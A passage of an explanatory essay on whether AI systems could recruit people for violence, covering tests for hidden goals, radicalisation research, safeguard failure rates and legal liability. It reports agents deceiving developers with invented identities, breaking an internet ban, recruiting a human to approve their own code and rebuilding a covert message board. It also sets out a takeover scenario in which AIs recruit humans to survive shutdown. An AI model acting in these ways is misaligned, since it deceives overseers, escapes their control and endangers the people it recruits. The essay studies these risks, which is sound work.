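AISI's agent turned to the software maintainer because it could not approve its own code and he could. The institute later simulated the incident to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra also invented identities to deceive developers, and first made legitimate contributions to win their trust. It sometimes did so even when AISI had explicitly forbidden it to use the internet. This makes the lack of such a ban a less convincing explanation of the original incident, although the developers in the test were simulated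 and Astra may have suspected this.

Getting someone to commit violence is much harder and riskier than tricking someone into approving code. Approving code takes one click, whereas a violent helper may panic, misunderstand, or tell a friend, and an attack brings a police investigation that could lead back to the system. A competent planner would nearly always find a better means, but an incompetent one might not. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might choose a violent plan because such plans are common in thrillers, even if the plan served its goal badly.

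There is now fairly good evidence that models have chosen to deceive and pressure people to finish a task. No known case shows a model choosing to use a person's violence to reach a goal.

### Telling a goal from a story

Four questions help distinguish a system that has a goal from one that is continuing a story. Does the system bring up the goal when nothing in the conversation suggests it? Does it keep the goal from one conversation to the next? When the person resists, does it change its tactics but keep the goal? Does it conceal the goal from people who might object?

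One "yes" is rarely enough, since a model playing a pushy character also keeps trying, and saved notes can carry a goal from one day to the next. Deleting the notes and starting a new conversation would show whether the goal came from the earlier conversation or from something more lasting, such as the model's training.

Each test also needs a comparison. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. A user who keeps asking a chatbot whether it suffers may be giving it cues too. A tester could run the same conversation but replace the alarming request with a harmless one, so that the persona begs the user to water a plant. If it begs just as hard, its persistence is part of the character and is not evidence of a hidden aim.

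Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a chatbot is hiding something. Suppose someone has told a chatbot to sell a car dishonestly. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To succeed, the chatbot has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage. A tester who plays both buyers can spot the pattern, because ordinary mistakes wouldn't depend on what each buyer knows. The same method could show whether a system tells a user one thing and a safety inspector another.

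Concealment would be strong evidence that a model has a goal, but not finding any would be only weak evidence against one, since a model that recognises the test could behave well until it ends. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence up to mid-2025 leaned against models having this kind of situational awareness, but that judgement now looks dated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to interpret its alignment results alongside its findings on how far the model knows it is being tested.

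Three invented cases show how to apply the questions. In the first, a man asks a chatbot to run an adventure game and never step out of it. As game master, the chatbot sends him to confront a villain, and when he says he is putting on his coat, it replies that the gate closes at midnight. In the second, a persona called Wren tells a lonely woman that it is a prisoner and begs her to free it. In the third, an agent pays a courier to deliver its user's parcel, as in Nadia's case.

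| Question | Game master | Wren | Courier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings up the goal unprompted? | No, the player asked for a quest | Unknown without a fresh conversation | No, its user set the goal |
| Keeps it across conversations? | Only through saved notes | Perhaps, but training on similar text could explain that | Yes, until the parcel arrives |
| Changes tactics when resisted? | Yes, but it may change the quest too | Yes, though a pleading character would | Yes, it raises the fee or asks someone else |
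| Conceals the goal? | No | Unknown without a test like the car sale | It has no need to |

The courier's agent is using a person to reach a goal, even though it fails the first test and has nothing to hide. The first test is therefore a better test of where a goal came from than of whether there is one. The game master has no goal outside the game, but it is far more dangerous than the agent if the player decides that the villain is his neighbour.

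Wren is the hardest case. Offering it dull but effective assistance would help show whether it was seeking its own survival or playing a character in a tragic romance. For example, the woman could offer to write to the company and ask it to preserve a copy of Wren. A system seeking its own survival should accept and later ask whether the company had replied, while a tragic character would be more likely to want a dramatic sacrifice.

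Even a sincere plea wouldn't make Wren safe. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on the "spiral" personas, argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely want to live peacefully with people while the pattern behind it spreads by exploiting them. A persona's apparent kindness or distress is therefore poor evidence of what will happen to its user.

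If the parcel in the third case were meant to hurt someone and the agent knew it, the agent would be deliberately recruiting a person for violence on behalf of a human client. This is the simplest way for both of the first two premises to be true. It also supports Mitchell's view that the more immediate danger is people deliberately giving capable agents the tools to cause harm.

### Reaching someone susceptible

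Lonely and troubled people already come to chatbots, so a chatbot doesn't have to search for them. More than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to AISI, and tens of millions worldwide report using companion services, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lopez found that the strongest predictors of a user's chatbot developing a "spiral" persona were use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But she also found grandmothers, teenagers and successful software developers among the people whose chatbots developed these personas.

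Most of these people would never hurt anyone. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe one type of lone attacker who plans the attack rather than acting on impulse, and who typically has a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems such as depression, and experience with weapons. Many people have all four of these characteristics, but almost none of them plan an attack.

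Attacks are so rare that ordinary training could hardly teach a model which users would commit one. The therapist model trained by Williams and colleagues did learn to pick out the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful advice, but it had many chances to learn from those users' ratings. To identify a future attacker, a model would have to reason from what each person had said, and attackers' own families and doctors have often failed to do that.

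This premise has the best support of the five if "susceptible" means lonely, attached or prone to delusion. If it means that a person could be led to violence, such people must exist among so many users, but nobody has shown that a model can identify them.

### Why changing an opinion rarely produces an act

McCauley and Moskalenko describe radicalisation as two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. Their model replaces the staircase that terrorism researchers once tended to use, in which violent ideas are a few steps below violent acts.

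| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel personally obliged to use violence | Terrorists, who break the law and target civilians |
| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathise with the cause but don't justify violence | Activists, who stay within the law |
| Base | Don't care about the cause | Do nothing for the cause |

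People can skip levels in either pyramid, and moving up one doesn't necessarily move them up the other. At least 5% of Muslims in the US and the UK told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which McCauley and Moskalenko project to about 50,000 adults in each country. They estimate that perhaps hundreds acted, and conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. That figure is a rough comparison of polls with known cases, since nobody tracked what the 50,000 did. But there is a similar gap between thinking about other extreme acts and committing them. In surveys of college students, about 45% reported suicidal thoughts and 5% had attempted suicide, while up to 91% reported homicidal thoughts.

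By that ratio, a chatbot that persuaded 1,000 people that violence was justified would lead at most about ten to act. The number may be lower, because people in violent movements usually have comrades, and a chatbot can praise someone but can't easily shame them in front of their friends. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a comparison of 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent radicals, in which the terrorists had often faced peer pressure and lived by a code of honour that rewarded violence.

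The separation between the pyramids also means that people can join in violence without holding radical opinions. Many do so out of love for someone already involved, a wish for status, or a need to escape their own problems. If a user loves a chatbot, it might not have to convert them to a cause. Losing social ties strengthens these motives. A group has more hold over members who have nobody else to turn to, and a user who talks only to a chatbot is in much the same position.

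McCauley and Moskalenko also describe a type of lone attacker who doesn't fit their model well, a normal and socially connected person who feels unusual sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, an American opponent of abortion, turned to illegal action after holding his stillborn granddaughter, and twice shut down clinics across the country with threats. A persona like Wren, which pleads that it is suffering, appeals to the same kind of sympathy.

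Whether a person commits violence also depends on opportunity. Humam al-Balawi called for jihad online for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan. An angry user whose chatbot only agrees with him still lacks an opportunity, as al-Balawi did during those months. A chatbot that also gives him a place and time to act, as Gemini allegedly did with Gavalas, may remove an obstacle that stops most people.

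The two-pyramids model comes mainly from research on political violence, so it may fit delusional users such as Soelberg, who belonged to no cause, less well. Its central distinction between opinion and action is fairly secure, however. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) notes that a rival theory of radicalisation also separates the two. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) cites surveys in which people's intentions to take legal action were distinct from their intentions to take illegal action, though a questionnaire can only measure intentions.

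The Gavalas case is the best evidence for the fourth premise as a whole. If the complaint is accurate, a man with no history of mental illness set out armed within about two months of first talking to a chatbot. That would show that such influence is possible, but not that a system could exert it at will. The persuasion experiments don't show this either, because they measured opinions, signatures and small gifts.

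### What would have to fail

Three safeguards can help prevent a model from leading a person to commit violence. Training can teach the model not to propose violence, monitoring can detect the conversation, and other people can notice that something is wrong.

In the AISI incident, training and monitoring both fell short, and alert people made up for them. AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It discovered the incident because its general security system detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from.

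Companies have since improved these protections. OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model handles requests for help with violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when only the wider context reveals the danger. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, welcomes OpenAI's decision to monitor its models widely for misaligned behaviour, including inside the company, but objects to broad claims about a model's alignment based on how often it misbehaves in simulated everyday tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

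Another limitation of most of these tests is that they examine what the model does when a user asks for help with violence, while in deliberate recruitment the model would be the one asking. A model could refuse every violent request and still propose something harmful in the middle of a long story, so developers have to test what it suggests as well as what it refuses.

The strongest reason to doubt the fifth premise is that every protection has to fail for an attempt to succeed. Suppose training prevents 80% of attempts, monitoring catches 80% of the rest, and other people stop 80% of those that remain. If the three work independently, only 0.8% of attempts succeed. But they may not be independent. If the persona first persuades the user to avoid his family, other people might stop only 20% of the remaining attempts, and 3.2% of all attempts would succeed. And no company monitors a freely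 available model that someone runs on a home computer.

The fifth premise therefore has moderate support for accidental harm, since Gavalas's conversations continued despite crisis referrals and dozens of automated flags. Its support is weaker for a deliberate attempt, because nobody has tested all three protections against a model that was trying to get around them. It is unclear how anyone could run such a test ethically.

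### A tiny success rate across many conversations

A model talks to so many people that it might succeed with at least one, even if it would almost always fail. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this argument.

Suppose a model tries to recruit ten million users for a violent act, and one in a million is willing. If each of those ten people has a 10% chance of doing what the model wants at the right time, there would be one success on average. If one in 1,000 users is alarmed enough to report the conversation, the company running the model would also receive 10,000 reports.

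Approaching ten times as many people would produce ten times as many successes and ten times as many reports. There would still be 10,000 reports for every success, so expanding the campaign can't make it less visible.

Choosing targets well would reduce the number of reports per success. Suppose the model approaches only the 10,000 users who seem most susceptible, and this group contains five of the ten willing people. It can expect half a success and ten reports, or 20 reports per success. If these users are so isolated that only one in 10,000 reports the conversation, the ratio falls to two. The danger therefore depends much more on how well a model can select people than on how many it talks to, and the evidence for the third premise leaves that ability most in doubt.

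Reports only help if somebody acts on them. The "spiral" personas spread for months even though their users posted about them constantly, and a company might easily dismiss a report of a chatbot asking for violence as role-play. But a single convincing transcript could lead a company to withdraw a model from everyone at once, a risk no human recruiter faces.

The argument also assumes that millions of conversations can serve one plan. Separate chats in an ordinary app have no way to coordinate, though agents with tools sometimes do. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents used one of the company's internal software systems as a message board for weeks, sharing passwords and assignments. When the company deleted the board, the agents rebuilt it another way.

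Scale is a much stronger reason to worry about accidental harm than about a model deliberately leading someone to violence. If a chatbot with a billion users helped push one in 100 million of them into violence each year, ten people would commit violent acts annually. That harm would occur even if these people were unreliable and nobody could direct them, because it wouldn't depend on a plan.

### Human allies in an AI takeover

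Some writers think human helpers could matter on a much larger scale. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks what would happen if AI systems about as capable as people worked together to overpower humanity, setting aside whether they would have that goal. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

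Karnofsky argues that AIs attempting a takeover could survive having their servers switched off by recruiting people to rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs could use deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment after the takeover. Because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities might be slow to see the danger. The AIs could then earn money, recruit more people and build weapons.

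*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that he leaves out geopolitics and how messy real plans are. This seems a fair criticism of the recruitment step. Helpers quarrel, change their minds and sell their stories, and governments watching one another's AI projects would have reason to investigate who was renting so many servers. But Karnofsky's helpers would have an easier task than someone recruited to carry out an attack. Renting a building is legal and ordinary, so the AIs could use unwitting helpers or pay people, and would not have to overcome anyone's horror of violence.

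Sufficiently advanced AI might not need human fighters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that human leaders trying to seize power could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. A coup has usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If machines can replace those people for a human leader, they could also replace them for an AI that controlled enough machines. Human helpers would therefore matter most before such machines are common, and they would be more useful for tasks like signing leases than for fighting.

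## Who is legally responsible when a chatbot or agent contributes to a crime

Someone who signs a lease for an AI system without knowing what the building is for has probably committed no crime. Prosecutors would look for whoever requested the signature, but if the AI system did so without human instructions, there may be nobody to convict. Civil courts, however, can make a company pay for harm that nobody intended, so most legal action over chatbots is civil, although Florida has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

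### Helping or encouraging a crime

In English law, an accessory is someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 lets a court punish accessories as if they had committed the crime themselves. Krook explains that prosecutors must prove that the accessory gave help or encouragement, meant to do so, and knew the essential facts that made the act a crime.

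Very little encouragement is needed for criminal liability. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal considered the example of a man who tells a husband that he is going to kill the husband's wife. If the husband replied "oh goody", that would be enough. By this standard, Sarai's "That's very wise" was ample encouragement for Chail, and Krook thinks a human who had written it would probably have been guilty. But prosecutors would also have had to prove that this person took Chail seriously and meant to encourage him. Someone who thought Chail was playing a game would have had a good defence.

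In law, an innocent agent is an unwitting helper who carries out the criminal act without a guilty mind. In the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She gave it to their child without knowing it was poisoned, and the child died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. The legal scholar Glanville Williams compared the innocent agent to a puppet, with the person pulling the strings as the real perpetrator.

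A chatbot can't be an accessory, because the law treats software as property and recognises a guilty mind only in people and, by a legal fiction, in companies. A system could pass Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention and still have no intent in law. It can't be an innocent agent either, because that term means a human being used by a guilty person.

When a criminal uses an AI agent, a court can treat the agent as a tool and convict the criminal. But when an agent hires unwitting helpers for a crime that no human wanted, there is nobody to convict. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

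### Krook's twenty combinations

To see how large the gap is, Krook takes five scenarios and asks whether each of four parties would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | No | No | No | If they knew |
| User tells the agent to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | If they knew or chose not to know |
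| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several users instruct the agent | If they intended it | No | Unlikely | If they knew or chose not to know |
| Several agents instruct one another | If they intended it | No | Very unlikely | If they knew |

By Krook's count, liability is clear in one of the 20 combinations and absent in nine. In the other ten, it depends on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence.

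The count of nine makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. Another is the user nobody can identify, who may well be guilty but is hard to catch. A crime can also lead to a conviction when only one of the four parties is guilty. The most serious gap is in the scenario where a user asks an agent to make money and it builds a pyramid scheme, because no one has committed a crime if the workers suspected nothing.

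In one respect, the gap is wider than Krook suggests. He says that a user who plans one crime is also liable for a bigger one of the same kind if they foresaw that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. A user who suspected that their agent might commit the bigger crime, but didn't want it to, is therefore harder to convict than under the old rule.

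Developers are hard to convict because courts rarely punish a failure to act. One exception is when someone has the power to control what another person is doing and doesn't use it, such as a car's owner who sits beside a dangerous driver and does nothing. Krook argues that a developer isn't present to intervene in this way when a user types a prompt. That seems right for most conversations, but much less so if the company's staff are reading a flagged conversation and could close the account.

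### Krook's proposals

Krook rejects prosecuting the AI itself. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could open a new chat. Banning the whole model would also affect everyone who used it lawfully.

He would instead make developers strictly liable for harm on a scale that threatens society, with no need to prove intent or carelessness. English law already treats some chemical pollution this way. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, as Australian law allows. A company that released agents with hardly any testing could then be found reckless even if no single executive was reckless.

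Strict liability would give developers a strong incentive to be careful. Krook acknowledges the objection that they already try to be, and that two decades of research have not eliminated "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He would make it a crime for users to bypass safeguards knowingly, but accepts that this could also apply to researchers who do so to find weaknesses.

For other users, Krook draws on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable for the harm it does. But an agent may misbehave for the first time without warning, and its user would then probably still escape liability.

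Krook's proposal to make hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks is the hardest to defend. A courier like Nadia knows less about the plan than anyone else and has the least money to pay for a mistake. Krook also suggests a more modest duty to make checks when a job is plainly suspicious, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. That would cover workers who prefer not to ask questions without punishing those who had no reason to ask.

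Another common proposal is to require a human to approve what agents do. Krook doubts this would work, because approving every step would make the agent very slow, and approving only critical steps could miss an ordinary-looking email that leaks a company's secrets. He is more sympathetic to registering each agent to a human owner, possibly through a company-like body that holds money a court could take.

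### Florida's cases against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the Florida State University shooting. KIOS's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a person had given Ikner, the accused gunman, the answers ChatGPT gave, "we would be charging them with murder". He demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, going back to March 2024, and acknowledged that the investigation was in uncharted territory. OpenAI said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

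Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, which Florida also requires of an accomplice. Ikner didn't announce a plan in the messages that Florida Phoenix quotes, so a person could have answered them without realising what he intended, and that person would not be guilty of murder. A jury might decide that anyone who had read that morning's questions must have realised. But no human was answering, so prosecutors would have to find criminal intent somewhere in the company. The training materials could help if they show what staff knew about such conversations.

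On 1 June Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. On 28 September he asked the judge for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from:

- developing new models without independent safeguards and approval
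- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 without written notice
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged
- presenting ChatGPT as having human attributes it lacks
- describing it as safe, reliable or accurate.

Much of the request has little to do with the shooting. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the request relies on incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and on a warning about loss of control from Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A ban on new models would not have changed what the existing ChatGPT told Ikner. The limits on prolonging conversations and on human attributes are more relevant to people like Soelberg, who grew attached to a persona.

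OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules. When FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* appeared, the judge had not ruled on the request and the criminal investigation had not yet led to charges. That month Uthmeier called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, so he may doubt that current law is enough.

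### Suing for damages

A family that sues doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, and usually needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. Most of the suits combine three claims. The first is that the chatbot was a defective product, for example because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The second is that the company was negligent, meaning it owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. The third is that the company knew of a danger and failed to warn people.

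A company can reply that software is not a product. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated it as a service. But the California case he cites for this is a 1984 tax dispute over programs delivered on punch cards, so it is a weak guide to an injury allegedly caused by a chatbot.

The most important ruling on these questions so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the suit to proceed. According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), she accepted that Character.AI could count as a product, that its maker owed a duty of care, and that Google could be liable both for supplying a component and for aiding the company. She dismissed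 only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

A judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The companies settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal. The parties in another family's suit against Character.AI, *Montoya*, agreed in principle to settle that same month. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, though they can adopt its reasoning.

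Families also have to prove causation. Ayanian explains that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test helps when there are two sufficient causes, such as Daniel's chatbot and the friend who also urged him to resign, because a court can hold that both were substantial. It doesn't give juries a way to separate a chatbot's influence from the effects of an illness.

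The Soelberg murder-suicide led to two lawsuits against OpenAI that raise different questions about causation. The estate of Soelberg's mother, Adams, sued in a California state court, where a judge has since combined the case with a dozen others. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks after the first suit. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the second suit because it overlapped with the first, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm, but he did not decide either question.

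### The companies' defences

**Free speech.** The First Amendment restricts lawsuits as well as laws, and a publisher is rarely liable when a reader commits a crime. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output deserved the same protection. Judge Conway replied that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She did not rule out that such output could be speech.

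Families try to avoid a free speech defense by suing over a chatbot's design rather than what it says. In the Florida State case, Tiru Chabba's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Design is easy to separate from speech when the fault is a missing age check or an ignored warning flag, but harder when the fault is sycophancy, which shows up only in what the chatbot writes. American law allows punishment for incitement only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action, so the lack of a guilty mind is a problem here too.

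Under **Section 230**, a 1996 federal law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This protects a forum from most lawsuits over its users' posts. The protection is harder to apply to a chatbot's reply, because the company's own model wrote it. A company could argue that the model only rearranges what users and websites supplied, but this is unconvincing when the chatbot has invented a mission or a conspiracy.

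A Delaware defamation case also bears on whether companies are liable for what their models write. The commentator Robby Starbuck sued Google over AI statements that falsely accused him of crimes. In July 2026 a judge let the case continue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Starbuck's evidence included AI output stating that 2,843,917 users had been shown such statements. Google objected that he was relying on a system he called unreliable. The ruling is a modest precedent because the judge had to give Starbuck the benefit of the doubt at that stage, and Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable.

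In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's suit. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, although many states make an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. Victims' families and survivors have since amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton reports.

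This defence is fairly strong if nobody at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages before the attack. It would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had read some of the attacker's messages. A company could draw the unfortunate lesson that it is safer not to read users' messages. Courts could discourage that by asking what the company should have known as well as what it did know.

A free and deliberate act by another person, such as the user, can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. OpenAI can argue that Ikner chose to shoot, and that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. This argument is weaker if the user was a child or severely deluded, or if the missing safeguard should have prevented exactly that act. It is also weaker against Adams's estate than against Soelberg's, because Soelberg was the user and Adams was his victim.

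In its motion to dismiss the Gavalas case, Google stresses that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times. A court could treat the referrals as reasonable care, or it could ask why the missions continued after them. If the complaint is accurate, Google would also find it harder to contest causation than OpenAI would over Ikner, because Gemini proposed the violence.

### What the new statutes require

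The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must cause significant harm or be likely to, but the harm can be to somebody else, so the ban could cover violence. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

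A chatbot that claims to be a real woman and invites a confused man to visit would fit the ban quite well. Sycophancy fits less well, because a company may have produced it by accident. The Act doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, and its fines don't compensate victims.

A separate EU directive on compensation for defective products requires member states to treat software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026. American judges still disagree about whether it is one. Victims can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving carelessness. They must still prove a defect and a causal link, though a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules don't cover products put on the market before 9 December 2026.

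California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, specifically regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

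SB 243 requires no procedure for threats against other people or for delusions. It would not have required Character.AI to prevent the reply that sympathised with children who kill their parents. Its extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age. Emma's parents are suing Google partly under this law, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Their claim could test whether an AI feature inside a search engine counts as a companion chatbot.

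Another California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, addresses the responsibility gap in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would stop a company from blaming a misaligned agent, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law does not affect criminal cases.

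California's SB 53, also in force since January, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers conduct by a model that would be murder if a human did it, but defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every attack described in the lawsuits falls far below that threshold.

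State laws like these may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override SB 243 and similar laws, and might also limit the lawsuits families can bring.
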